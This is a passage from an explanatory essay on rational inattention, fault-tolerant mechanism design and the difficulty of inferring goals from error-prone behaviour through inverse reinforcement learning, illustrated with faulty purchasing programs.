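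We can check the result for the purchasing program. Suppose either supplier is equally likely to be the cheaper one, by 10. Let k be the cost of a unit of information and p the share of orders the program gets right. Its average saving is 10p, and the information it needs is ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Greater accuracy is worth its cost up to the point where

10 = k ln[p/(1 − p)].

Version A gets 90% of orders right, so its error rate is optimal if k is 10/ln 9, or about 4.6.

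| Error rate | Average overpayment per order | Cost of attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.88 | 2.88 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.68 | 2.68 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 0% | 0 | 3.15 | 3.15 |

Eliminating the remaining errors would save the program 1.00 per order but add 1.48 in attention costs. Version A's record is therefore equally consistent with a perfect optimiser and with a faulty machine in which a loose connection spoils one comparison in ten. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) makes the general point that standard choice data do not separate what people want from what they perceive.

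Rational inattention can also produce consistent errors. If one supplier is cheaper on at least nine orders in ten, a buyer facing the same cost of information does best to use that supplier every time without reading the quotes. The buyer then errs only when the other supplier is cheaper, and an observer could easily mistake these errors for loyalty.

In Matějka and McKay's model, an agent never chooses an option that is worse than another in every possible situation. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) extends the model to agents who struggle to identify which option is which. These agents can end up with a clearly worse product without deliberately choosing it, and they are drawn towards the most common features. This might explain why a shopper misses one cheap listing among seven more expensive copies.

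### Can a cost excuse any error?

We calculated the 4.6 from the error rate it was supposed to explain. An error rate of 30% of orders would have been optimal at a cost of 11.8, and a rate of 1% at a cost of 2.2. More complicated errors can be optimal under more complicated costs. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for one given set of prior beliefs, rational inattention can reproduce the choices of any additive random utility model, a large family of noise models that includes logit.

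Deciding whether to deliberate also takes time, which can lead to a regress. Suppose comparing two quotes takes one unit of time, and the program first spends two units working out whether the comparison is worthwhile. It would have done better to compare them immediately. It could first check whether the working out is worthwhile, but that takes time too. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding how to deliberate is often harder than the original decision.

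A bounded-optimal agent avoids the regress because its designer finds the best program in advance, and the agent only has to run that program. For people, Lieder and Griffiths assign the designer's role to evolution, learning and development.

This answer spares the agent the problem, but someone or something still has to solve it. The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that finding a bounded-optimal program is typically intractable, and that which program is best depends on the problems we expect the agent to face. Lieder and Griffiths accept that evolution and learning have limits too, so they don't expect people's shortcuts to be perfect. We therefore can't infer that a shortcut is the best available because people use it, and need other evidence.

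### Conditions that any cost must meet

Not every pattern of errors is optimal under some cost. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, identify two conditions that choices must satisfy:

- **No improving action switches.** Look at all the occasions on which the agent chose a given option. No other option would have been better on average across those occasions.
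- **No improving attention cycles.** The agent could not have raised its total payoff, before costs, by exchanging the attention it gave to different problems.

To apply the test, an observer needs to know how often the agent chooses each option in each situation. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes that the observer must also know the agent's prior beliefs and what each option was really worth.

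Version A satisfies the first condition, because whichever supplier it picks is the cheaper one nine times out of ten. Version B violates it, because it always picks the more expensive supplier for toner and would save money by switching to the other. If each supplier is the more expensive one on half of the toner orders, version B must be distinguishing between the quotes, since it couldn't keep picking the wrong supplier by chance for long. Tossing a coin would take no attention and save an average of 5 per toner order, so no cost of information can justify what version B does.

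Testing the second condition requires at least two problems. Suppose version A errs on 10% of orders when the quotes differ by 10, but on 15% when they differ by 20. Compared with always paying the higher quote, it saves an average of 9 on the first kind of order and 17 on the second, or 26 in total. If it swapped its levels of attention between the two, it would save 8.5 and 18, or 26.5 in total, and the total cost of attention would stay the same, whatever each level costs. The program therefore misses a gain of 0.5, and no cost of information makes its choices optimal. In Caplin and Dean's example, accuracy similarly falls from 3/4 to 2/3 when one of the prizes doubles.

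Caplin and Dean prove that the two conditions are also sufficient, so if an agent's choices satisfy both, some cost of attention makes them optimal. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) relates this test to GARP and describes it as a test of relative optimality. The test compares the attention an agent gave to one problem only with the attention it gave to others, so an agent that wastes attention in the same way in every problem can pass.

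For example, suppose a loose connection spoils 10% of comparisons at every price gap. The agent would gain nothing by swapping attention between orders, so its choices pass the test. They fit an agent that can reach 90% accuracy at no cost but can't exceed it. If each unit of information costs 4.6, however, the error rate should fall as the price gap widens. Raising the stakes can therefore rule out a particular information cost, but we can't tell from a constant error rate whether the agent has a fault or a fixed limit on its attention.

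### Changing the stakes and measuring the cost

Caplin and Dean also ran experiments. People learnt more when the rewards were higher, and they focused on the differences that mattered most. These results rule out theories in which learning does not respond to incentives.

Caplin and Dean also found that adding a new option could affect how often people chose the existing ones, by making information more valuable. Suppose the company's regular supplier charges 95. A rival charges 90 during sales, which are on half the time, and 110 otherwise. Finding out whether a sale is on costs 3. A buyer who checks pays 92.5 on average, plus 3 for checking, so it is cheaper to use the regular supplier without checking. Then a third supplier enters the market, charging 70 when the rival has no sale and 130 when it does. Checking now reduces the average total to 83, so the buyer checks every time and buys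 from the rival during its sales, which raises the rival's share of orders from zero to half.

Matějka and McKay point out that in any random utility model, adding a new option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. An increase in how often an existing option is chosen after a new one is added is therefore better evidence of deliberate attention than an error rate that fits the logit formula.

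An even more direct test is to establish the cost before looking at the errors. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) shows that a known cost restricts how an agent can behave across different sets of options, and develops a test from those restrictions. In some experiments, researchers control how much people lose by taking longer. For example, they may ask people to judge, at their own pace, whether more dots are moving left or right, and encourage them to earn as many points per second as possible. The researchers can then calculate how many points people lose for each extra second of looking.

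According to Lieder and Griffiths, people in such experiments gather more information than is optimal before they decide. In research on planning, people used their time fairly well but not optimally. They achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time taken, and agreed with the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. The result shows that a theory of optimal effort can fail a test when researchers don't adjust the assumed penalty for effort to fit people's errors.

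The company can run a similar check on its program. At 4.6 per unit of information, a perfect comparison of two quotes would cost 3.15. If the company finds from its computing bill that a perfect comparison costs only 0.02, version A is losing 1.00 per order to save at most 0.02. Unless careful comparison has some other drawback, such as delaying urgent orders, the saving does not justify the errors.

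The AI models in Allouah and colleagues' web shop were sensitive to the size of the discount. This fits the idea that attention takes effort, but it doesn't show that they saved any effort by missing the cheapest listing.

### Breakdowns that save nothing

Some errors save no time, attention or computation. The reversed sign in version B doesn't make its code shorter or faster. The corrected program could run on the same machine at the same speed and would spend less on toner, so version B is not bounded-optimal. A faulty memory chip that changes a stored price doesn't save the program any work either.

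The company may save money by not looking for the reversed sign, which explains why it tolerates the error but doesn't make the reversed sign a good way to buy toner. If finding the error would cost the company 500, and it will lose only 100 on the program's 100 remaining orders, it should leave the error alone.

Broken hardware is harder to classify, because bounded optimality judges a program relative to the machine it runs on. Suppose a damaged processor makes careful comparisons so slow that the best procedure is a quick comparison that is wrong 10% of the time. A program that uses the quick comparison is then optimal for the damaged machine, though it would not be for a working one.

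## How should the others act when some players may be faulty?

A damaged program may trade with other companies for a long time before anyone finds the cause of its errors. Those companies can't wait for a diagnosis, but if they plan for anything the program might do, they don't have to interpret it at all. Planning this way is more cautious than using a model of random errors, which assigns each mistake a probability.

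Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, calls a player faulty if it fails to choose the action that leads to the outcome it most prefers, given what everyone else does. Eliaz is mainly concerned with mistakes, but the theory also covers saboteurs and people with unusual goals, because Eliaz assumes nothing about how faulty players behave. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, give the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network. Almost 70% of its users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses. Sharing used bandwidth and risked a lawsuit, and people could download files without sharing any. The users who shared may have been irrational, or they may have enjoyed providing music to others. A designer doesn't need to know which if the network works well regardless of what a few users do.

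### Best whatever a few players do

In Eliaz's model, the sound players (those who are not faulty) know that at most k players are faulty. They don't know who the faulty players are, exactly how many there are or what they will do. In a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best whatever the faulty players do, as long as the remaining players follow theirs. If a* is the equilibrium, M is any group of at most k other players and S is everyone else apart from player i, then

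uᵢ(a*ᵢ, a*ₛ, aₘ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*ₛ, aₘ)

for every action aᵢ that player i could take and every combination of actions aₘ that the group M could take. With k = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With k = n − 1, where n is the number of players, each player's strategy must be best whatever all the others do.

Many games have no such equilibrium. In the invoice game, the auditor's best choice is to check toner if the supplier pads the toner invoice and paper if it pads the paper one. If the supplier might be faulty, the auditor has no strategy that is best in both cases.

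A faulty player can cause a bad outcome even when the others have a safe strategy. Suppose three buyers value a cartridge at 120, 100 and 70. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is best whatever the others bid. If the buyer who values the cartridge at 70 bids 700 by mistake, that buyer wins and pays 120, so the cartridge goes to the person who values it least even though the other two bid correctly.

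### Choosing rules that tolerate mistakes

Eliaz therefore asks which goals a designer can achieve despite faults. The designer has a choice rule, which lists the acceptable outcomes for each set of preferences. The players know one another's preferences, but the designer doesn't. The designer must write a mechanism, a set of rules that turns the players' messages into an outcome. Every fault-tolerant equilibrium must lead to an acceptable outcome, even after up to k players depart from it, and every acceptable outcome must result from some equilibrium.

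Eliaz proves that a suitable mechanism exists if there are at least three players, k is less than n/2 − 1, and the choice rule meets two conditions:

- **k-monotonicity.** Suppose the rule accepts outcome c under one set of preferences but not under another. Then there must be some outcome b such that at least k + 1 players originally liked c at least as much as b, and at least one of them now prefers b.
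- **No veto power.** If at least n − 1 players consider an outcome the best available, the rule must accept it.

The number k + 1 matters because any group of that size includes at least one sound player. A lone objector might be faulty, so the mechanism shouldn't let one person overturn a result. The limit on k ensures that all the faulty players plus one sound player are still a minority. With five players, the theorem covers one faulty player, and with ten it covers up to three.

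One of Eliaz's mechanisms allocates a single prize. Suppose the company has one new printer for five departments, and at most one department is faulty. Each department would most like the printer for itself. Otherwise it wants the printer to go to the department that needs it most, and it would rather nobody had it than see it go to any other department. The departments all know that Design needs it most, but head office doesn't. Each department names a recipient and lists some departments as supporters. Head office then applies these rules:

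1. If at least four departments name the same recipient, that department gets the printer.
2. If exactly three agree, their choice still gets it, unless the other two both name the same third party, meaning a department other than themselves. In that case, the third party gets it.
3. Otherwise, head office keeps the printer, unless exactly one department has named itself and correctly listed another department that also named it. That department then gets the printer.

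If everyone else names Design, one faulty vote for Sales doesn't change the result, because Design still has four votes. Legal could give the printer to Sales by voting for Sales too, but it would rather Design had it. Legal can't use the second rule to win the printer for itself, because the rule only works for third parties.

Suppose everyone names Sales. If Legal thinks a faulty colleague in Accounts might name Design, it does better to name Design too, because the two of them can then overturn the result. So everyone naming Sales is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium. The third rule also makes disagreement unstable, because a department that expects someone to deviate and vote for it would want to name itself and list that supporter.

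Everyone naming Sales is still an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because no department can change the result alone. Eliaz acknowledges this problem but argues that players are unlikely to settle on such an outcome, because each would have to predict what the others expect of the faulty players. This defence is weak if the departments have named Sales every year for a decade, since everyone then knows what to expect.

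Ortner (2015), in *Direct Implementation with Minimally Honest Individuals*, shows that a simpler rule can work if each player prefers to be honest whenever lying gains them nothing. The players report the situation. If more than half of them make the same report, the designer acts on it, and otherwise the designer chooses a fixed default. With at least five players and one possible fault, the only fault-tolerant equilibrium is for everyone to tell the truth.

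### When staying at the table is a risk

A strategy can be the best response to other people's faults and still leave a player badly off. Abraham and colleagues therefore use two conditions. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can make any of its members better off by deviating. It is t-immune if no player who follows it is worse off when up to t others do something else. An equilibrium that meets both conditions is (k, t)-robust. Eliaz uses k for the number of faults, which is t here.

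In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Halpern (2008) illustrates the difference with a bargaining game. Suppose ten companies send programs to negotiate a joint discount on toner. If all ten programs stay until the end, each company gets 2. If any program leaves early, its company gets 1 and the companies whose programs stayed get 0. Everyone staying is a k-resilient equilibrium for every k, because no coalition can improve on 2. But it is not even 1-immune, because a single departure cuts the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0.

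Whether a sound program should stay depends on how likely the others are to leave by fault. If each does so independently with probability p, staying is worth 2(1 − p)⁹ on average. At a probability of 0.01, that is about 1.83, so staying is better than leaving, which is worth 1. At 0.1, it is about 0.77, so a sound program should leave even if it expects the other sound programs to stay. The break-even probability is about 7.4%.

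Everyone leaving at once is also an equilibrium. It gives each company 1, and it is fault-tolerant for up to eight faults, because a program that stays gets nothing as long as anyone else leaves. A designer who insisted on tolerating even one fault would have to reject the equilibrium in which everyone stays. If faults occur only 1% of the time, rejecting it lowers each company's average payoff by 0.83.

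According to Halpern, robust equilibria often don't exist, but some games have them if the players can use a trusted mediator. In one standard problem, a general must tell the other soldiers to attack or retreat, and some of the soldiers, perhaps including the general, are traitors. All the loyal soldiers must make the same decision, and if the general is loyal, they must follow the general's order. This is easy with a mediator, because the general tells the mediator, who tells everyone else. Without a mediator, a soldier who hears "attack" from the general and "the general told me to retreat" from a comrade can't tell which of them is lying.

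In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) work out when players can replace a mediator by exchanging messages. The last column below shows the smallest group that can do so when players act alone (k = 1) and one may be faulty (t = 1).

| What the players have besides private messages | Condition | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
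| Known payoffs and a way to punish deviations | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| Broadcasts that everyone receives | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted registry of public keys | n > k + t | 3 |

In the last three rows, the replacement is approximate, so a player might still gain very slightly by deviating. In groups below these limits, some equilibria need a mediator, although others may not. The registry must also be trustworthy, so trust in the registry partly replaces trust in a mediator.

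### Safety in numbers

The bargaining game becomes more vulnerable to faults as more companies join. With 100 programs and a 1% chance of a fault in each, the value of staying falls from 1.83 to 0.74. In many other large games, each player has little effect on the others, so faults do less damage.

Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, use the example of people deciding whether to go out during a pandemic. Staying at home is worth h, a number between 0 and 1, and going out is worth 1 minus the share of other people who are out. In one equilibrium, each person goes out with probability 1 − h. With 101 people, one person's decision changes another's payoff by at most 0.01. If five people ignore the equilibrium, each of the others could gain at most 0.05 by changing plans.

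*Fault tolerance in large games* (Gradwohl and Reingold, 2014) generalises this result. If no player has much influence on any other, every Nash equilibrium is approximately fault-tolerant, meaning that a sound player can gain only a little by changing strategy. The number of faults the equilibrium can withstand grows in proportion to the number of players.

A weaker result holds for anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others take each action but not on who they are. These games have at least one approximately fault-tolerant equilibrium, for a number of faults that grows with the square root of the number of players. The bargaining game is anonymous, and its equilibrium of this kind is the one in which everyone leaves. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the most robust equilibrium is a good one.

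### Malicious players

An agent that tries to cause harm might do more damage than one that makes mistakes. In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer define the price of malice as the ratio of a selfish group's costs with malicious members to its costs without them, excluding the malicious players' own costs.

In one model, computers are arranged in a grid, and each owner can pay for antivirus software or risk infection. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads through neighbouring computers that lack the software. Malicious owners falsely claim to have installed it.

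A row of seven computers shows the same effect. Suppose the software costs 1 and an infection costs 2. If only the middle computer has the software, each of the others has a 3 in 7 chance of infection and an expected loss of 0.86, so its owner won't pay 1 for protection. The middle owner will pay, because without the software all seven computers would be connected and the owner's expected loss would be 2. But if the middle owner is lying about having the software, any infection spreads along the whole row.

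Now suppose the owners know that one of them may be lying, and each plans for the worst case. Then it is stable for every other computer in the row to have the software, starting with the second.

| Owners' expectations | Total cost if nobody lies | Cost to the six honest owners if one lies |
|---|---|---|
| They suspect nobody, and one computer appears protected | 6.14 | 12.00 |
| They plan for one liar, and three computers appear protected | 4.14 | 4.29 |

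The suspicious owners are better off even when nobody lies. Selfish owners ignore the benefit that protecting their own computer brings to their neighbours, so they normally buy too little protection, and fear leads them to buy more. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the fear factor, and show that malicious players can improve the welfare of a selfish group if its members know about them and are highly averse to risk. But fear helps here only because it makes people do something that benefits others, whereas in the bargaining game it makes them leave.

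### A small chance of an irrational partner

Rational players may also change their behaviour because a partner might be irrational, even if the partner is in fact rational. Suppose the company and a supplier will trade for a fixed number of months. Each month, both decide whether to be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each earns 3, and if both cheat, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns 0. In the last month, cheating earns more whatever the other side does. Since both will cheat then, neither has a reason to be honest the month before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first month.

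In experiments, people often cooperate anyway. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson offered an explanation in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), showing that players may cooperate if they are uncertain about each other's options, motives or behaviour.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the supplier always plays tit for tat, which means being honest in the first month and then copying the company's previous move. The company expects a rational supplier to cheat every month. It could do the same, or it could be honest until the supplier cheats and cheat in the last month regardless. Over N months, the second plan earns 2(N − 1) more against tit for tat and 1 less against a rational supplier, so it is the better plan if they trade for at least six months. If the chance of tit for tat is only 1%, they need to trade for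 at least 51 months.

So if the relationship is long enough, cheating every month is no longer an equilibrium. A rational supplier has a reason to imitate tit for tat until near the end and then cheat. An observer who saw months of honest trading couldn't tell whether the supplier was following a fixed rule or calculating its own advantage.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested this model experimentally and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well. But there are other explanations for cooperation. Halpern points out that a trader who plans to cheat in the last month must count the months. If counting takes memory, using memory lowers a trader's payoff, and later payoffs count for sufficiently less than earlier ones, then two rational traders can both play tit for tat in a long enough game.

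The prediction also depends on which kind of irrational player people expect. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky study large, anonymous groups in which some members may always take the same action. They show that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be impossible if people meet at random and don't know how many such players there are. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) find that being able to identify one another may not be enough to restore cooperation. If some people never contribute to a public good, a large population can't sustain voluntary contributions even if it can pay contributors, though it may succeed if it can penalise those who don't contribute.

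In these models, we therefore have to say how the irrational players behave before we can predict what the rational ones will do, a problem that Eliaz avoids.

### Where does the bound come from?

Eliaz's approach doesn't need such a description, but it does need a limit on the number of faulty players, which all the non-faulty players must know. Eliaz compares the designer to an engineer who tells customers how many failures a computer network can withstand. If each of ten players is independently faulty with probability 0.1, more than three will be faulty about 1.3% of the time. In those cases, a mechanism built to tolerate three faulty players would offer no guarantee.

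Overestimating the number of faults can also cause problems. A mechanism designed for k faults may fail if the players know there are fewer, because some bad outcomes become stable again. If the five departments knew none of them was faulty, they could all go on naming Sales. Eliaz left open whether one mechanism could work for every number of faults up to k.

The players also need to know a lot about one another. *Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies* (Doghmi and Ziad, 2007) extends the theory to traders with different information, but its result requires that if k traders may be faulty, any k traders together know everything about the situation. With one possible fault, every trader must know everything.

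The assumption that faults are few is hardest to defend when the players are copies of the same software. If the five departments used copies of one program to choose who should get the printer, a reversed sign in the code could make all five name the department that needed it least. Head office would see a unanimous vote and give that department the printer under the first rule.

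## Can a goal be inferred from behaviour that contains errors?

Head office gave the printer to the wrong department because it treated five faulty votes as evidence of need. Anyone who infers a goal from behaviour risks a similar mistake. Suppose the company has lost its written instructions and wants a new program to learn the job from version B's orders. If the new program treats every order as a good example, it will learn to overpay for toner.

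### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Someone has to supply the reward function. This is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but hard for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from examples of behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Developers can then train a program on that function, hoping it will act sensibly in situations the examples didn't cover.

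Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

Economists have a similar method called dynamic discrete choice. Denmark, for example, had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data could not show what a tax cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and co-authors estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other policies. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

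In both fields, researchers usually search for the reward function whose optimal behaviour comes closest to what they observed. Since real behaviour is never perfectly regular, they allow for some randomness, typically with the logit formula, in which the agent chooses better options more often. AI researchers tend to treat this randomness as error, but economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, assume that the person knows something the observer doesn't, so a choice can look random and still be optimal.

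Version A picks the more expensive supplier on ten orders in 100, which fits both interpretations equally well. On the first, it made ten mistakes that cost the company 100 in total. On the second, it made no mistakes, because the more expensive supplier had some hidden advantage worth more than 10 on each of those orders.

### A planner applied to a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this ambiguity is much wider than a disagreement about noise. It describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the agent's reward function and p is its planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's competence and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

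Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π for every reward function.

More observations would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that have never come up. Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. The observer can't infer the scale of the rewards from behaviour, but this is harmless because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. And if an agent is known to be optimal, watching it in enough different environments can rule out most of the wrong reward functions. This doesn't work if the agent may be irrational, because it may be irrational in every environment.

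The table shows six pairs that all produce exactly version B's orders.

| Planner | Reward | Errors in 100 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best option, but reverses the comparison for toner | Low prices | 10 |
| Always chooses the best option | Low prices, except on toner, where high prices are better | 0 |
| Reverses every comparison except for toner | High prices | 90 |
| Produces version B's policy whatever the reward | Nothing matters | 0 |
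| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what version B does, 0 for anything else | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what version B does, 0 for anything else | 100 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate pairs. In the first, the planner alone determines the behaviour and the reward is empty. In the second, the reward copies the policy, as in Shah's construction. The third negates both parts of the second, so version B becomes an agent that fails at everything it tries to do.

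Kripke's sceptic could describe a calculator's answers as faultless quus or as faulty addition. Likewise, the number of errors we attribute to an agent depends on the goal we assume it has. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

### Half of the maximum regret

The ambiguity would be harmless if a program could find some policy that served all the possible goals tolerably well. It can't. Regret is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one for a given reward function:

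Reg(π, R) = V(best policy for R) − V(π).

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and co-authors, which implies that whatever policy the new program follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

The purchasing example shows why. Suppose the new program takes the lower quote on n of the next 100 orders, and the two quotes always differ by 10. The program loses 10 × (100 − n) if the goal is low prices and 10 × n if the goal is high prices. These losses add up to 1,000, the most any policy could lose under either goal, so at least one is 500 or more. A program that tossed a coin would lose 500 on average under either goal, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. The same reasoning applies in general, because a policy that does well under R does badly under −R.

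This is a worst case, and it depends on taking seriously the possibility that a company wants high prices. In practice everyone would dismiss that possibility, but because of what we know about companies, not because of version B's orders.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. They argue that this preference makes things worse:

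1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy in a few lines of code, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can write down each of the three degenerate pairs in a few more lines. They are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into its opposite. If it is simple to say that someone wants money and pursues it fairly well, it is about as simple to say that they want to lose money and are bad at it.
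4. A pair that matched human judgements about which actions are mistakes would contain a lot of information that isn't in the policy, so it would be more complex than the degenerate pairs.

The first three steps follow from the definitions once we fix a suitable programming language. The fourth is a conjecture supported by some evidence. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each product, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and the order of the questions can change what someone says about their own values.

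The fourth step is much less convincing for version B. "Minimise cost, but reverse the comparison for toner" is barely longer than a description of the policy, so the sensible pair is about as simple as the degenerate ones. We still can't identify the sensible pair by its simplicity, but simplicity doesn't count against it either. The conjecture is about humans, whose biases nobody has managed to describe so briefly.

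The argument also depends on the programming language in which we measure length. We could make the sensible pair the simplest by far by inventing a language in which its code is "00" and every other pair's code is enormously long. A pair's length in one language differs from its length in another by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them, but depending on the languages we choose, that amount can be arbitrarily large.

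Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations have short code, such as applying a planner to a reward, finding the action with the highest reward and reversing two signs. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition easily. Anyone who rejects the condition needs a reason to prefer a language that gives the sensible pair a short code, and it is hard to think of a reason that doesn't assume we already know which pair is sensible.

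Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much, because the degenerate pairs can run about as fast as the policy. If we require only a simple reward, the pair in which nothing matters ranks first, and if we require only a simple planner, the other two degenerate pairs rank highly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture that used one of them for half of the orders and another for the rest.

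People nevertheless routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and can't be learned from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions.

### Using bets to find mistakes

Economists also need such assumptions to say what is good for someone who makes mistakes. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) propose to get them from a second kind of choice, bets that reveal what people believe. They would compare these beliefs with the true probabilities, then look for a theory of the mistake that also explains people's other choices. They believe that people's goals show in their behaviour even when people fail to achieve them, as long as we understand how they go wrong.

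Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads six times, and a woman can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45. Heads gives her the better chance of winning, 27.5% against 22.5%. If she bets on tails anyway, and she likes money and doesn't care how the coin lands, she must think tails has at least a 55% chance. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

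Knowing about the mistake makes her other choices easier to interpret. Suppose that after six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails, she asks for the reverse. Her tastes would seem to depend on the coin if we didn't know that she expects a streak to end. Since we do, we can see that she always asks for blueberries on the outcome she thinks more likely, so she prefers blueberries.

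The same approach could settle the more important question of why small investors trade so often that fees take a substantial part of their returns. They may enjoy trading, or they may overestimate how well the shares they buy will do. If they also bet that those shares would outperform others, that would suggest a mistake.

The company could try this on version B by asking it which supplier's toner costs less per cartridge and rewarding correct answers. Suppose the program's designers built it to answer such questions as accurately as it can. If it names the more expensive supplier, it has a false belief, perhaps because it confuses boxes with cartridges, and its toner orders are failed attempts to save money. If it names the cheaper supplier and still buys from the other one, its beliefs aren't at fault, and it could have either a reversed sign later in the code or a real preference for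 expensive toner.

The method depends on assumptions that choices can't test, for example that the woman doesn't enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads. Köszegi and Rabin reply that standard economics has the same problem. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might still like best to have the death imposed on them without any choice, and dislike it only when cake is also available. Their choices could never refute this, because cake is available whenever they make the choice. Economists are right to ignore this possibility, but in doing so they rely on an assumption that choices can't test.

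A more serious difficulty is that two theories of the same mistake can lead to opposite advice. In one of Köszegi and Rabin's examples, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit herself to that if she could, but asks for it during labour. The later choice serves her better if she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, but the earlier one does if she truly wants a natural birth and loses her resolve. Her prediction was wrong under both theories, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to find other situations in which they predict different behaviour.

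Observing a person's bets also doesn't help when none of their beliefs is false. Sugden's prizewinner knows the odds, but their choice depends on how they think of the €100. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested a rule for such cases that needs no theory of mistakes. It treats one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, however the choice is framed. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as a default, that affects the choice but is not part of what the person gets. The rule doesn't rank the options for the prizewinner, or for an employee who would join a pension plan under one default and stay out under the other.

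Somebody still has to decide what counts as a frame. If the product's name is only a frame for version B, then version B's orders contradict each other and the rule doesn't establish whether a lower or higher price is better for it. If the product is part of the option, version B never takes the cheaper toner, so the rule implies that more expensive toner is better for it.

### Assuming a particular kind of error

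AI researchers more often specify in advance what kind of mistakes an agent makes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and co-authors, who assumed that people might be short-sighted or give too much weight to the present, and estimated these biases together with people's preferences.

If the assumption is wrong, the inferred goal may be slightly or severely wrong. A researcher who assumes logit choice for version A but gets its precision wrong will misjudge how much weight the program gives to price, but will still infer that it prefers low prices. Version B buys the more expensive toner every time, so a researcher who assumes logit choice will wrongly infer that it strongly prefers expensive toner, and will become more confident with each order.

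A wrong assumption about an agent's foresight can also mislead us. Suppose a buyer chooses toner at 90 over toner at 100, although the cheaper toner will cause repairs costing 20 next month. If we assume that the buyer plans ahead, we must conclude that it doesn't much mind paying for repairs. But if it looks only at this month's bill, its choice reveals nothing about how it feels about repairs. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses mathematically how far an agent can depart from each of the standard models before the model leads to wrong conclusions about its reward function.

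**Drivers with limited attention.** Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, reverse the usual problem by assuming that they know a driver's goals and trying to infer what the driver overlooks. Their simulated drivers choose which objects to attend to, then plan the best route as if nothing else were there. A driver who tends to ignore ice may therefore drive straight over it.

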